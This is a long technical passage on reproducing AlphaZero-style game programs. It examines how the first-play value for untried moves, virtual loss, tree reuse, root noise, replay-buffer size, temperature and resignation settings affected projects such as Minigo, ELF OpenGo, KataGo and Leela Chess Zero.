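The PUCT rule needs an average value Q for every move, but an unvisited move has no average. DeepMind's papers set its Q to 0, which means a draw on the scale from −1 to 1 but a loss on the scale AlphaZero used.

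The value given to untried moves affects every part of the tree, because the search keeps adding new positions whose moves all start without visits. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) therefore warns that this choice can change the search's behaviour however long it runs.

Suppose the player to move is slightly behind, and every move that the search tries turns out to be worth −0.2 on the scale from −1 to 1, a winning chance of 40%. The exploration constant is 2.5. After 100 rollouts, move A, with a probability of 0.5, has 62 visits, and move B, with 0.3, has 38. Move C has a probability of 0.005 and no visits. A's total is then

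−0.2 + 2.5 × 0.5 × 10 / 63 = −0.002,

and B's is slightly lower. C's bonus is 2.5 × 0.005 × 10, or 0.125, to which the search adds the first-play value.

| First-play value | C's total | Next rollout goes to | Rollouts before C's first visit | The same if every tried move is worth +0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw (0) | 0.125 | C | 100 at most | about 530 |
| Parent's value (−0.2) | −0.075 | A | about 160 | about 160 |
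| Loss (−1) | −0.875 | A | about 4,400 | about 9,500 |

The last two columns are calculated as if A and B keep sharing the visits in proportion to their probabilities, and they leave out all other moves. The parent's value is the average value of the position where the player is choosing, so it is +0.2 in the last column.

If an untried move counts as a draw, the breadth of the search depends on who is ahead. For the losing player, untried moves look better than those already tried, so the search tries nearly all of them, often more than 200 in Go. For the winning player, untried moves look worse, so the search stays with the few it has tried. If an untried move takes its parent's value, the search is equally broad for both players. If it counts as a loss, the search is narrow for both, and a move with a low prior probability can go unvisited in all 800 rollouts of a self-play move unless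 the root noise raises that probability.

The first-play value also changes what the exploration constant does. If untried moves take the parent's value, move C gets its first visit after about 160 rollouts whatever the constant, because the constant cancels out of the comparison. If untried moves count as losses, the exploration bonus has to make up a large fixed gap in value, which takes far more rollouts with a smaller constant. At ELF OpenGo's constant of 1.5, C would get its first visit after about 11,700 rollouts instead of 4,400.

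AlphaZero's high exploration constant makes its search explore more, while its pessimistic first-play value makes it explore less, so a project that copied only one of them would search differently from DeepMind's program. KataGo combines a low constant with a more generous first-play value, so comparing only the two programs' constants is misleading.

CrazyAra, a program that plays crazyhouse (a form of chess in which players can put captured pieces back on the board as their own), at first counted untried moves as draws. This led to over-exploration, especially when the moves already tried had negative values. As a stopgap, the developers made the search permanently drop moves that had few visits and had not improved on the position's value. In matches against the player JannLee, this caused a serious failure at long time controls, when the search discarded the one move that would have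 defended against a mate threat. The developers later set untried moves to −1 and wrote that the published 0 had caused "a lot of misunderstandings and confusion".

A fixed first-play value in the middle of the range also did poorly in direct matches. Cazenave (2021), in *Batch Monte Carlo Tree Search*, ran 400-game matches between Go programs that differed only in this setting. Against the average value of the moves already tried, the fixed value won 13% of games when both sides used 32 rollouts and 1.75% when both used 256, deficits of about 330 and 700 Elo points. A third rule, which uses the value of the best move tried so far, did better than the fixed value but still lost to the average, winning 38% of games with 32 rollouts and 27% with 512.

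Cazenave's experiment did not test the loss value that AlphaZero used, so it cannot show whether DeepMind's choice was good. It also used an already trained network, so it does not show which rule produces the best training games. Pascutto had asked Lai whether DeepMind ever considered a draw or the parent's value instead of a loss. The best evidence on how these three values compare in training comes from Minigo, whose developers tried them all.

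### Minigo's three answers

Minigo's first run gave untried moves an initial value of 0, as the AlphaGo Zero paper instructs. Around the 95th network of the second run, the developers noticed "weird ping-ponging behavior" in the search and switched to the parent's value. This seemed reasonable because both players would then look for moves that improved on the current position. By the end of the run, the developers were fairly confident they had resolved this ambiguity in the papers, and they kept the parent's value for later runs.

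By September 2018 Minigo had reached professional strength but was still weaker than Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, and its developers had few differences from the papers left to test. In run v11 they went back to valuing untried moves at 0, partly to rule out that difference. They had worked out that, with values from −1 to 1, this would spread the losing side's visits over all legal moves and concentrate the winning side's on one. They also considered that DeepMind might have intended this. Go programmers had already discussed the question on their mailing list, and they still disagreed after one of the main AlphaGo Zero authors replied.

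After a few hundred networks, v11 was gaining strength more slowly than earlier runs, and its rule for resigning lost games had become unstable. Self-play games normally end early when one side's estimated chance of winning falls below a threshold. Minigo played 10% of its games to the end to measure how often a player would have resigned a game it went on to win, and in v11 that rate fluctuated widely.

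According to the developers, once one colour began to win more than half its games, the other colour had to play with a diluted search, which put it at a further disadvantage. The measurement also lagged because games without resignation take longer to finish, so the developers could not correct the threshold in time. They stopped the run after three days.

The developers considered the question open. The networks in v11 were still improving at predicting professional games, though more slowly than with the parent's value, and the developers thought a better way to set the threshold might make the idea work. They had used the exact published number, but on a scale where it meant something else.

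During run v14, at around network 280, the Minigo developers read on a Leela Chess Zero forum that DeepMind had initialized untried moves as losses, and they did the same from then on. In *Results* they report that the network then gained "dramatically in strength", though they don't quantify the gain, and that the run's best network soon surpassed every earlier Minigo network.

Treating untried moves as losses also made the search follow one line deeply before turning to the next. The developers had noticed this when they first considered the loss value, but had dismissed it as pathological and so had never seriously tried that value. Using the loss value made v14 the first Minigo run whose networks could reliably read ladders. A ladder is a sequence in Go in which one player chases a group of stones across the board, and each side has only one sensible move at every step. Following a ladder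 requires depth and almost no breadth, so this kind of search suits it well.

v14 could read ladders that v12, the best of the earlier runs, could not, so the developers were unsure at first whether v14 was stronger in general or was only winning easy points from ladders. Results against outside programs convinced them that it was stronger in general.

Because the switch came in the middle of a run, the improvement might also have come from continued training. That is less likely because run v15, which used the loss value from the start, overtook v14 early and finished slightly stronger. The networks from both runs predicted moves and results more confidently than those from earlier runs.

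The two runs still do not completely isolate the effect of the first-play value. Before v14, the developers had also replaced the system that selects training positions, and the new one updated the resignation threshold within minutes instead of hours. They thought this had probably helped v14 escape random play faster early in training. But the change was in place before network 280, so it does not explain why strength rose when it did.

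### A choice that programs still make differently

When DeepMind's pseudocode appeared, Leela Chess Zero's developers added an option to score untried moves as losses, but kept their old rule, which used the parent's value, as the default. They tested the option in December 2018 together with several other changes, so unlike Minigo, they have no separate result for it.

Their program's documentation describes a rule close to the old one. An untried move starts at the parent's value minus an amount that grows with the total probability of the moves already tried, on the reasoning that the remaining moves are probably worse. KataGo's rule has the same form, with a reduction of 0.2 × √(probability of the moves already tried). In the example above, where A and B have a combined probability of 0.8, this would lower C's starting value by 0.18. C would then get its first visit after about 470 rollouts,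 which is between the results for starting it at the parent's value and starting it as a loss.

Other programs value untried moves differently. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* attributes this variety to major earlier work that left the setting "undiscussed and undocumented", and it uses the plain average value of the moves already tried.

*MiniZero* (2023), a framework for training AlphaZero-style programs, adds one imaginary loss to that average by dividing the sum of the moves' values by the number of moves plus one. This is the same as including an extra value of 0, which is a loss only if values run from 0 to 1. If they run from −1 to 1, a 0 is a draw, and including it raises the estimate for a losing player.

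Even ELF OpenGo's rule for valuing untried moves is hard to establish from the literature. Tian and colleagues' published table of settings omits the first-play value. According to Cazenave, ELF uses the value of the best move tried so far. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* instead reports that Tian used the parent's average or a value reduced by a fixed offset. These descriptions are incompatible, but a programmer can settle the matter by reading the public code.

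The problem has reappeared in newer search methods that fill in values for untried moves when they compute the improved move probabilities. *Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) notes that this can give a large probability to moves the search never visited, and its method chooses only among visited moves.

The original misreading also persists in Leela Chess Zero's *Alphazero Primer*, a page in the project's documentation, which gives AlphaZero's value for an untried move as 0, "i.e. draw value". The same project had announced in December 2018 that AlphaZero treats such moves as lost. A newcomer who built a search from the primer's account would get the configuration that Minigo's developers abandoned after three days.

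## How do virtual loss, tree reuse and root noise change the search?

In the search described so far, each rollout ends before the next begins. This would waste most of the hardware's capacity, because the network runs on GPUs or TPUs, which evaluate a batch of positions in little more time than a single one. On Facebook's GPUs, Tian and colleagues saw evaluations per second rise almost in proportion to batch size up to 16 positions, then more slowly up to 128.

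### How virtual loss fills a batch

Collecting several positions from one search is awkward because the PUCT rule is deterministic. The statistics in the tree stay the same until the network returns a value for the first position, so the next rollout reaches the same position. Virtual loss changes the statistics before then by recording a temporary loss for each move a rollout passes through. The program replaces this loss with the network's value when it arrives.

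If a move has 10 visits and a total value of 5 on the −1 to 1 scale, its average value is 0.50. A virtual loss of 1 adds one visit and subtracts 1 from the total, which lowers the average to 4/11, or 0.36. A virtual loss of 3 lowers it to 2/13, or 0.15. The extra visits also shrink the move's exploration bonus.

Now suppose A has a probability of 0.5, and another move B has a probability of 0.3, 5 visits and an average of 0.35. With an exploration constant of 1.5, A scores 0.764 and B scores 0.640, so the first rollout selects A. After a virtual loss of 1, A drops to 0.614 and B rises to 0.650, so the second rollout selects B. With a virtual loss of 0.1, the first eight rollouts would all select A, and many of them would probably end at the same position.

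The essay *AlphaGo Zero* (2017) describes virtual loss as adding a visit without adding any value, and estimates that it lets a program do about 50 times as much work on one game at once. Four TPUs with 8 positions each account for a factor of 32, and the rest comes from choosing the next batch while the TPUs work on the current one.

On a scale from 0 to 1 that is a loss, but on a scale from −1 to 1 it is a draw, and A's average would fall only to 0.45. The opposite mistake is to subtract 1 on the 0 to 1 scale. A's total there is 7.5, so its average would fall from 0.75 to 0.59. That is 0.18 on the wider scale, almost as large a drop as a virtual loss of 3 causes. The value scale, which DeepMind left unclear, therefore affects virtual loss too.

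### What DeepMind published about it

The AlphaGo Zero paper specifies batches of 8 positions, but its one sentence on virtual loss gives the purpose and not the size. The AlphaZero preprint adds nothing on the subject, and the pseudocode that erenon copied searches serially, without virtual loss.

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) lists a virtual loss of 3 for the original AlphaGo. That program averaged a value network's estimate of each move with an estimate from quick random games, and it applied the virtual loss only to the second. If both estimates for move A were 0.50, a virtual loss of 3 would lower the combined value to about 0.33. This is close to the 0.36 that a virtual loss of 1 gives in a program without random games, so anyone who copied the 3 into an AlphaGo Zero rebuild would have roughly doubled the effect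 it had in AlphaGo.

*Practical Massively Parallel Monte-Carlo Tree Search Applied to Molecular Design* (2020) reports that other researchers thought AlphaGo added virtual loss only after a rollout had finished. The 2016 AlphaGo paper invites this reading by explaining virtual loss under the heading for the final, "backup" phase of a rollout, and the AlphaGo Zero paper mentions it in the same place. Adding the loss that late would be pointless, because it is meant to divert other rollouts that start before that rollout finishes.

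### How large should the virtual loss be?

Tian and colleagues chose a virtual loss of 1 because, on ELF OpenGo's scale, each parallel rollout is then counted as a loss until it finishes. They then played games between copies of the program that differed only in this constant. The values in the Elo column are calculated from the win rates in those games.

| Virtual loss | Win rate against a virtual loss of 1 | Elo difference |
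|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22% | −220 |
| 0.2 | 37% | −92 |
| 0.5 | 49% | −7 |
| 1 | 50% | 0 |
| 2 | 32% | −131 |
| 3 | 36% | −100 |
| 5 | 30% | −147 |

Values of 0.5 and 1 are about equally good, and every other value in the table is at least 90 Elo points weaker. The win rate is lower at 2 than at 3, so the figures probably have an error of at least a few percentage points. Tian and colleagues don't give the number of games.

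The larger limitation is that the sweep used the finished network that had played professionals, so it shows which constant plays best, not which produces the best training games. In training, a virtual loss that pushes rollouts onto weaker moves also changes the search probabilities that the network learns to copy. The best value should also depend on how many rollouts run at once and on the exploration constant. *Minimax Strikes Back* (2020) still uses the same virtual loss of 1 and cites ELF OpenGo for the technique.

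Cazenave proposed a gentler alternative, the "virtual mean", which adds a visit whose result equals the move's current average. Move A would go from 5/10 to 5.5/11, so its value would stay at 0.50 and only its exploration bonus would shrink. This avoids treating a good move as a bad one, but it diverts rollouts more slowly. In the example above, the first seven rollouts would go to A.

### Minigo's test with smaller batches

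Unlike Facebook, Minigo's developers tested a different number of parallel rollouts in training. Their previous runs collected eight positions at a time from each search. For run v12, they reduced this to two and played twice as many games at once to keep the hardware busy.

They were particularly concerned about ladders, where only one line of play matters. If a search picks eight positions at a time, only one can extend the ladder. The other seven have to go elsewhere, and their values lower the average of the correct line. The line can also grow by only one position per batch, because the program needs the network's move probabilities for one position before it can choose the next. A search of 800 rollouts can therefore extend the line at most 100 times with batches of eight and 400 times with batches of two.

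The best v12 networks were slightly stronger than those of earlier runs, but the gain was within the usual spread between runs. They still misread ladders and lost to Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, even with extra rollouts. The developers had also delayed the last cut in the learning rate, enlarged the replay buffer to a million games and stopped training on positions after move 400, so the small gain may have come from those changes. Changing the first-play value two runs later fixed the ladder problem.

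A program can avoid virtual loss in self-play by filling each batch with positions from different games. Minigo did this in an early run, and *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) describes a recent system that does it on eight GPUs. Each game then takes longer to finish, so the training data are older when they reach the network. The method doesn't help in a match, where there is only one game to search. In matches against Stockfish, Braun's program ran one rollout at a time for searches of up to 1,000 rollouts, 4 at a time for 10,000 and 16 at a time for 100,000.

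### Keeping the tree between moves

With tree reuse, the position after a move becomes the root of the next search and keeps the visits and values below it, while the program discards the rest of the tree. Both the 2016 AlphaGo paper and the AlphaGo Zero paper describe this, but Minigo's developers wondered whether it applied to self-play or only to matches. The pseudocode adds to the doubt because it builds a new tree for every move.

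The doubt comes from root noise, which raises the probabilities of some random moves at the root during self-play. The retained visits were made before this noise was added. In December 2018 Pascutto raised the problem with Lai on the TalkChess forum. Leela Chess Zero had switched tree reuse off to preserve the noise's effect, while Leela Zero had kept it on. Lai answered that DeepMind always reused the tree, except in special tests, and added fresh noise to the new root before each search.

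How much tree reuse weakens the root noise depends on how the program counts retained visits. Suppose that all moves are equally good, so visits are proportional to the moves' probabilities, and that noise raises one move's probability from almost 0 to 0.075. A fresh search of 800 rollouts gives that move about 60 visits. If the program carries over 700 visits and counts them towards the 800, only 100 rollouts remain, and the move gets about 30. If it carries over 400, the move still gets about 60, because the exploration bonus favours moves that have few visits for their probability, and the remaining 400 rollouts are enough for such moves to reach their share. If the program makes 800 new rollouts however many visits it retained, tree reuse doesn't weaken the noise in this example.

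The AlphaGo Zero paper's "1,600 simulations" per move most naturally means new rollouts, but neither Lai's answer nor the pseudocode settles this. If it does mean new rollouts, Leela Chess Zero gave up useful search results to solve a problem that barely affected DeepMind's program.

### Why the noise depends on the number of legal moves

Without noise, a move that the network wrongly dismisses might never get a visit, and the network would never learn its mistake. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero therefore replace the network's probability p at the root with

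P = 0.75 p + 0.25 η

where η is the move's share of a random total of 1. The shares come from a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter α decides how evenly they fall. A small α gives most of the total to a few moves.

AlphaZero used an α of 0.3 for chess, 0.15 for shogi and 0.03 for Go. Silver and colleagues wrote in the main text of the preprint that they scaled the noise "in proportion to" the typical number of legal moves, but in the Methods section they wrote "inverse proportion". The α values match the Methods section, since Go has the most legal moves and the smallest α.

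The scaling keeps the noise on a similar number of moves in each game. Chess has about 35 legal moves in a typical position, and 35 × 0.3 is 10.5. An empty Go board has 361 points, and 361 × 0.03 is 10.8. In both games the noise falls mainly on about ten moves. Each gains roughly 2 percentage points of probability, enough for about 17 of 800 rollouts if all moves are equally good. If Go used chess's 0.3, the noise would spread over more than 80 moves and give each two or three rollouts, too few to discover much.

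DeepMind used one fixed α for each game, while other programs adjust it to the position. KataGo's α is 0.03 × 361 divided by the number of legal moves, so it equals AlphaZero's on an empty full-size board and rises to 0.13 on an empty 9-by-9 board. The Othello program in *Artificial Scientific Discovery* (2024) uses 10 divided by the number of legal moves, capped at 1. Late in a game of Go, with 100 legal moves left, AlphaZero's noise falls mainly on about four moves and KataGo's still on about eleven.

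Noise alone may not be enough to reveal a good move. Wu observed that the network's first evaluation of such a move could be poor, and the search would then drop it. For example, if AlphaZero's search first valued a noise move with a probability of 0.0225 at 0.3 on the 0 to 1 scale in an even position, the move would get only about three of 800 rollouts.

Once a root move has received a visit, KataGo guarantees it at least √(2 × P × N) rollouts, where N is the number of rollouts so far. In this case that is six. Most moves that the noise promotes are bad, so KataGo later subtracts the forced visits from the training target unless the move proved good. It also turns noise off in the quick searches it uses for most self-play moves, because it doesn't train the move probabilities on those searches.

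### Noise that adds up to 11

The papers specify a Dirichlet distribution for the root noise, and standard functions for it return values that add up to 1. The pseudocode doesn't divide its random numbers by their sum, so the 361 numbers for an empty Go board add up to 10.8 on average, with a standard deviation of about 3.

A literal copy would therefore multiply 10.8, instead of 1, by 0.25. The root probabilities would add up to

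0.75 + 0.25 × 10.8 = 3.46

and noise would make up 78% of them instead of 25%. A move to which the network gives 40% should keep at least 30% after mixing. In the literal copy it keeps 0.30 out of 3.46, or about 9%, plus whatever noise it happens to receive. All the exploration bonuses at the root would also be about 3.5 times too large in total, as if someone had raised the exploration constant from 1.29 to about 4.5 for that one position.

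The search would still move visits away from moves that turned out badly, so the program would not play at random. But root visits are the network's training target, so in positions where many moves are about equally good, which is common early in a game, the network would mostly learn to imitate random numbers. Chess has the same problem, because its 35 moves and larger α also give a sum of about 10.5.

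In Go, the error shrinks as the board fills up. With 33 legal moves, the numbers add up to 1 on average, as they should. With 20, they add up to only 0.6 on average, and noise makes up 17% of the probabilities. A literal copy would therefore explore far too much in the opening and slightly too little at the end.

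## Which games should the network train on, and how many?

Root noise and the search settings shape the moves in self-play. Other settings control how long the program keeps each game, how often the network trains on it, when moves stop being random and when a losing player resigns. DeepMind published values for most of these, but some are hard to interpret without knowing what hardware it used.

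### What the replay buffer trades off

A small replay buffer holds recent games by the strongest networks so far, but with so few games, the network may memorise their results instead of learning to judge positions. A large buffer holds more varied games, but many of them come from older, weaker networks.

The best size probably changes during training, because the first games are almost random and soon worthless. KataGo's buffer therefore grows. Wu gives its size, in positions, as

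c × (1 + β × ((N/c)^α − 1) / α)

where N is the number of positions generated so far, c is 250,000, α is 0.75 and β is 0.4. After 2.5 million positions the buffer holds 35% of everything the program has generated. At the end of the main run, after 241 million, it holds a little under 10%.

Braun's chess program also starts with a small training window of 600,000 positions, which grows towards 20 million. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026) describes the same approach in AlphaZero.jl, an open implementation of AlphaZero, but says too much else differs for a controlled comparison with the paper's own AlphaZero. Minigo's developers tried discarding the earliest games faster and saw no dramatic change in how soon their networks got past random play, so the benefit may be modest.

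KataGo's final buffer holds 22 million positions from roughly 380,000 games, while DeepMind's holds some 125 million positions from 500,000 games. The gap in positions is much larger than the gap in games because KataGo stores only about 57 positions per game, compared with about 250 for DeepMind.

A published maximum also doesn't specify how many games to collect before training begins. Tian and colleagues used the same maximum of 500,000 games but found that they needed a minimum too, because otherwise the network started training on a handful of games and overfitted before more arrived. They split the buffer into 50 queues and required at least 200 games in each, or 10,000 in total.

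The buffer may also need to grow late in training. When the learning rate falls, successive networks differ less, so their games do too. Minigo's developers doubled their buffer to a million games in run v12 for this reason. Tian and colleagues saw training become unstable at a learning rate of 0.00001 and suggested that a larger buffer might help.

### How many games for each training step?

How often the network sees each position depends on how many new games arrive for each training batch, not on the buffer size. AlphaGo Zero's three-day run produced 4.9 million games and trained on 700,000 batches, or 7 games per batch. Tian and colleagues give 30 games per batch for AlphaZero and 13 for ELF OpenGo. The table adds ratios calculated from other runs, and its last column adjusts for differences in batch size.

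| Run | Self-play games | Batches | Positions per batch | Games per batch | Games per 2,048 positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, 3 days | 4.9 million | 700,000 | 2,048 | 7 | 7 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | 29 million | 3.1 million | 2,048 | 9.4 | 9.4 |
| AlphaZero, Go, preprint | about 21 million | 700,000 | 4,096 | 30 | 15 |
| ELF OpenGo | 20 million | 1.5 million | 2,048 | 13 | 13 |
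| Minigo, v9 | 14 million | 700,000 | 2,048 | 20 | 20 |
| KataGo | 4.2 million | 3.7 million | 256 | 1.1 | 9 |
| Braun (chess) | 3.25 million | 408,000 | 2,048 | 8 | 8 |

AlphaZero and ELF generated nearly the same number of games per position trained on. AlphaZero generated 30 games per batch and ELF 13, but AlphaZero's batches were twice as large.

Tian and colleagues found that a ratio well below 10 games per batch hindered training, probably because of severe overfitting, but they don't report the ratios they tried. At 7 games of 250 moves per batch, AlphaGo Zero trained on each position about 1.2 times. ELF drew about 0.6 positions for each new one it generated. KataGo and Braun's program trained on each stored position about four times and still became very strong.

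Repeated positions are therefore not always harmful. Wu points out that a game gives only one independent result, however many of its positions the network sees, so the number of games probably matters more for learning to predict results. The limit of 10 may also be specific to ELF, since AlphaGo Zero reached its reported strength below that limit.

The ratio of self-play games to training batches depends on hardware, which sets the speed of both self-play and training. Facebook's 2,000 self-play GPUs produced about 52,000 games an hour, while one machine with eight GPUs trained on about 3,900 batches, a ratio of about 13 games per batch. A second training machine would have halved the ratio to below 7, so the team decided against adding one. A group with 200 self-play GPUs and the same training machine would get 1.3 games per batch, even if it copied every published hyperparameter correctly.

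The ratio also changes how much of training a buffer of a given size covers. At 7 games per batch, AlphaGo Zero's 500,000-game buffer covers the last 71,000 batches, a tenth of the three-day run. Facebook copied that buffer size for ELF, but at 13 games per batch it covers only the last 38,000 batches, or 2.5% of the run.

Even this calculation is uncertain for AlphaZero. The 13-day Go run that Silver and colleagues reported in *Science* used the same number of training batches and self-play TPUs as the preprint's 34-hour run. Unless much of the self-play hardware stood idle, the longer run produced several times as many games per batch. If the pseudocode's buffer of 1 million games was used in that run, the buffer may have held games from only the last few thousand batches.

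A program can keep the ratio of training to self-play from depending on hardware by making one wait for the other. The ratio then becomes an explicit setting that others can copy. Braun's trainer allows four uses of each new position, so a block of 500 batches needs 256,000 new positions, and training stops until self-play has supplied them. Minigo's developers added a similar wait in run v14.

### Minigo and the 25,000 games

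DeepMind wrote that AlphaGo Zero's best player generates 25,000 games in each iteration. Minigo's developers first took this to mean that every new network plays 25,000 games. In their second run, they played about 12,500 games per network and trained each network on 1 million positions instead of DeepMind's 2 million, which kept the ratio of games to training positions the same.

Around network 165 they compared this with DeepMind's totals of about 5 million games over 700 checkpoints, or roughly 7,000 games per checkpoint. They cut their own games per checkpoint to 7,000 and doubled the training positions to 2 million, which reduced the number of games per 2,048 training positions from about 26 to 7.

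Both of DeepMind's numbers can be right, because a checkpoint in AlphaGo Zero generated games only after beating the current best network. The 4.9 million games make 196 sets of 25,000. If each set came from one best player, a new player took over after every three or four checkpoints on average. Minigo had no such test, so its count of networks is not directly comparable to AlphaGo Zero's count of best players.

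When run v5 stalled, the developers listed too few new games per network among the possible causes, and in run v7a they raised the corrected number to between 15,000 and 20,000. Run v10 produced 22 million games and 865 networks, or about 25,400 games per network, almost exactly the figure they had started with. According to *Results*, playing more games per network seemed to make no real difference.

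### When should moves stop being random?

AlphaGo Zero chose only the first 30 moves of each self-play game at random, and Lai confirmed that AlphaZero did the same. Silver and colleagues mentioned both proportional and greedy move selection in the AlphaZero preprint, but not when the program switches from one to the other.

Leela Chess Zero kept the temperature constant throughout each game, so its developers looked for a single value that would vary the openings without causing too many endgame blunders.

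The random moves also distort the network's value estimates. Suppose a chess endgame is a draw with correct defense, but the temperature gives the defender a 2% chance of a losing blunder on each turn. Over 50 turns, the chance of at least one blunder is 1 − 0.98^50, or 64%. If the attacker risks nothing, the attacker wins 64% of these games, and the network learns to value the drawn position at about +0.64 on a scale from −1 to 1. That value is correct for the training games but too high against a careful opponent, who will not blunder in this way.

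Leela Chess Zero had this weakness. In the forum thread where Lai answered questions, Pascutto explained that the program evaluated theoretically drawn endgames as winnable because, in training, one side eventually blundered. Leela Chess Zero's developers also called the temperature settings the "main culprit" behind the poor endgames.

They changed the temperature together with other settings, so they never measured its effect alone. Still, the explanation predicts the particular error the program made, which supports it better than a general gain in strength after the change would have.

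KataGo lowers the temperature gradually, from 0.8 to 0.2. If one move has 90% of the visits and another has 10%, the program picks the second about 6% of the time at 0.8 and about once in 59,000 times at 0.2. The exact cutoff can also matter slightly. Minigo's developers changed theirs from move 31 to move 30 because an odd number of random moves gave Black one more than White.

In its second run, Minigo also raised the visit shares to the eighth power before training on them, as a compromise between the full distribution and a target containing only the chosen move. This turns a 60–40 split between two moves into 96–4. The developers later leaned towards training on the unaltered shares.

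### Resigning lost games

Resigning once the estimated winning chances fall below a threshold saves computation and keeps long endings that are already decided out of the training data. But if the threshold is too high, the program resigns games it could have won, and the network trains on wrong results. DeepMind therefore played 10% of games to the end and set the threshold automatically so that fewer than 5% of games were wrongly resigned.

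The other 90% of games can be recorded with the wrong result, which at the full 5% error rate would affect up to 4.5% of all games. To test how much such errors matter, one of Minigo's developers reversed the results of some training examples and found that reversing 5% of them was enough to increase the network's value error dramatically. DeepMind's limit is close to the level that caused harm in the Minigo test.

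The share of games played to the end, which Minigo's developers call calibration games, also affects training. If there are too few, the network loses its ability to play endgames. It can also enter a loop in which early resignations lower its estimated chance of winning and it then resigns even earlier. If there are too many, positions from already decided games take up too much of the training data.

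Minigo tried three values:

- 5% in the later part of the second run and in run v7a, which improved quickly and then stopped. The developers noticed that other projects played far more games to the end. Leela Zero had gone from 100% to 20%, and Leela Chess Zero was still at 100%.
- 20% in runs v7 and v9. Run v9 reached professional strength but lost to the best Leela Zero network of the time.
- 10%, DeepMind's value, from run v10. The best v10 networks beat the best v9 networks convincingly.

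The developers gave much of the credit for v10 to the return to 10% and to a longer period at the middle learning rate. But they changed both at once, along with the number of games per network and the rotation of training positions, so we can't tell from this run how much either contributed.

Setting calibration games at "10% of games" also leaves their share of training positions unspecified. Minigo's calibration games lasted two or three times as long as its other games. If a program samples positions uniformly from the whole buffer, as AlphaGo Zero did, then 10% of games supply 18% of positions when they are twice as long as the rest and 25% when they are three times as long. In run v9, Minigo drew four positions from every game, so 20% came from calibration games. From run v14 onward, it fixed their share of positions at 10%.

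ELF OpenGo had a different problem with resignation early in training. Its network overestimated White's chances, so Black resigned too soon and the buffer filled with White wins. The value loss, which measures the error in predicted results, then fell sharply because the network could predict White every time without judging positions any better. If White wins 90% of the games, a network that always gives White a value of 0.8 has a squared error of 0.36. If wins are even, a network that cannot tell who is ahead and always predicts 0 has an error of 1.

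Predictions like these would encourage Black to resign even sooner. Tian and colleagues stopped this feedback loop by sampling equal numbers of Black wins and White wins, and the loss then returned to normal. DeepMind sampled uniformly from all positions and reported no such correction.

KataGo avoids the resignation threshold by finishing every game. Once the losing side's winning chances have been below 5% for five turns, KataGo searches less and stores fewer positions, down to 10% of them when the chances reach zero. Wu's printed formula for the reduced search appears to have its two limits reversed, since it gives the most rollouts to the most hopeless positions. Wu published the code, so readers can check what the program does.

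### Bugs that look like bad settings

A bug can slow learning, just as a wrong setting can. Batch normalisation caused trouble for both Facebook and Minigo. During training, it rescales signals inside the network using the average and spread of the current batch, but during play it uses stored averages that the software updates gradually.

Tian and colleagues found that the stored averages often lagged behind the changing network, so the network played worse than it should have. After every 1,000 training batches, they ran 50 extra batches through the network and stored the plain averages over those batches. This made performance noticeably better and more consistent.

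Minigo's first run had batch normalisation "entirely wrong", which its developers think slowed learning by about a factor of ten. The network still learned to play 9-by-9 Go at a good amateur level. Early in the second run, the developers corrected the part of the network that predicts results, but they corrected the part that predicts moves only after about 500,000 games. The error in predicted moves then fell sharply.

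Shuffling was another source of error. All positions in a game share one result, so a network that sees many of them close together can learn to recognise the game. In Minigo's third run, the value error fell far below 0.6 (about 85% correct predictions), the level the developers expected from DeepMind's paper. They suspected poor shuffling. The network also gave very different values to the same board after rotation or reflection, another sign that it had memorised positions. They ended the run after finding a major bug in their rewritten data code that meant the network was effectively training on noise.

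By comparing their error with DeepMind's published figure, the developers could tell that a low number was a warning sign. Without that figure, they might have mistaken the drop for success.

Run v5 shows how hard it can be to find the cause of a failure. Someone cut the learning rate by mistake at network 192, and the team restored it at 207. After a later cut, the network improved briefly and then lost nearly all its gains, until its predictions of results on unseen games were worse than chance. The developers considered three possible causes: poor shuffling, a learning rate that was too aggressive and too few new games. They spent the rest of the run changing settings to narrow down the cause, then restarted from network 173 with better shuffling, larger batches, a lower learning rate and more games per network. The new run, v7a, improved quickly but stalled much as v5 had. The developers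 restarted from network 173 again, this time suspecting that they played too few games to the end.

Minigo's v9 run was successful, but it trained without rotating its positions until about network 115 because a developer had not checked an option's default value. DeepMind had rotated AlphaGo Zero's training positions from the start.

### Testing the settings on small boards

Small games make it practical to test training settings one by one. Wang, Emmerich and colleagues (2019), in *Hyper-Parameter Sweep on AlphaZero General*, used a simple open implementation to learn Othello on a 6-by-6 board. They tried three values for each of 12 hyperparameters, keeping the others at their defaults. A default run took 44 hours, so testing all 531,441 combinations would have taken about 2,700 years on one GPU.

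Wang and colleagues' replay buffer results show why training loss is a poor guide to buffer size. Their program plays 50 games per iteration and keeps the games from the last 1, 20 or 40 iterations. Keeping only the latest iteration gave the lowest loss, which they attribute to overfitting, but keeping 40 produced a stable Elo rating soonest, by iteration 60.

For the temperature, drawing 10 moves at random gave better results than drawing 15 or 20, in a game of at most 32 moves. The lowest exploration constant, 0.5, gave the lowest loss, but both 0.5 and 2.0 produced stronger play than the default of 1.0. With only one run for each value, these differences could be due to chance.

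Wang and colleagues changed one setting at a time and left interactions between settings to future work. In their program, however, buffer length interacts with the number of training passes, because each iteration trains on the whole buffer ten times. The network trains 10 times on a game that stays in the buffer for one iteration, and 400 times on a game that stays for 40. Enlarging the buffer therefore changes both the age of the games and how often the network sees them, whereas in AlphaGo Zero it changes only their age. It also raises the training time from 26.5 to 50.7 hours. Because the best buffer length in this program depends on the number of passes, it cannot simply carry over to a program that draws random batches.

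Newer work has not separated these effects either. *Reproducing AlphaZero on Tablut* (2026) rebuilt AlphaZero for a Nordic board game in which the two sides have different pieces and goals. It doubled the buffer from 8 to 16 iterations, about 4.2 million positions, but added rotated boards to the training data in the same step, so any gain could come from either change.

Results from small boards may also fail to transfer. Minigo's developers found 9-by-9 Go a poor test because even badly broken code had worked there. Braun considered tuning a chess program on 7-by-7 and 9-by-9 Go, but the first player had a strong advantage, games were short and the network quickly learned to predict results. Braun decided settings tuned on these games were unlikely to suit chess and ran the experiments on chess instead.

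## Should a new network have to beat the old one?

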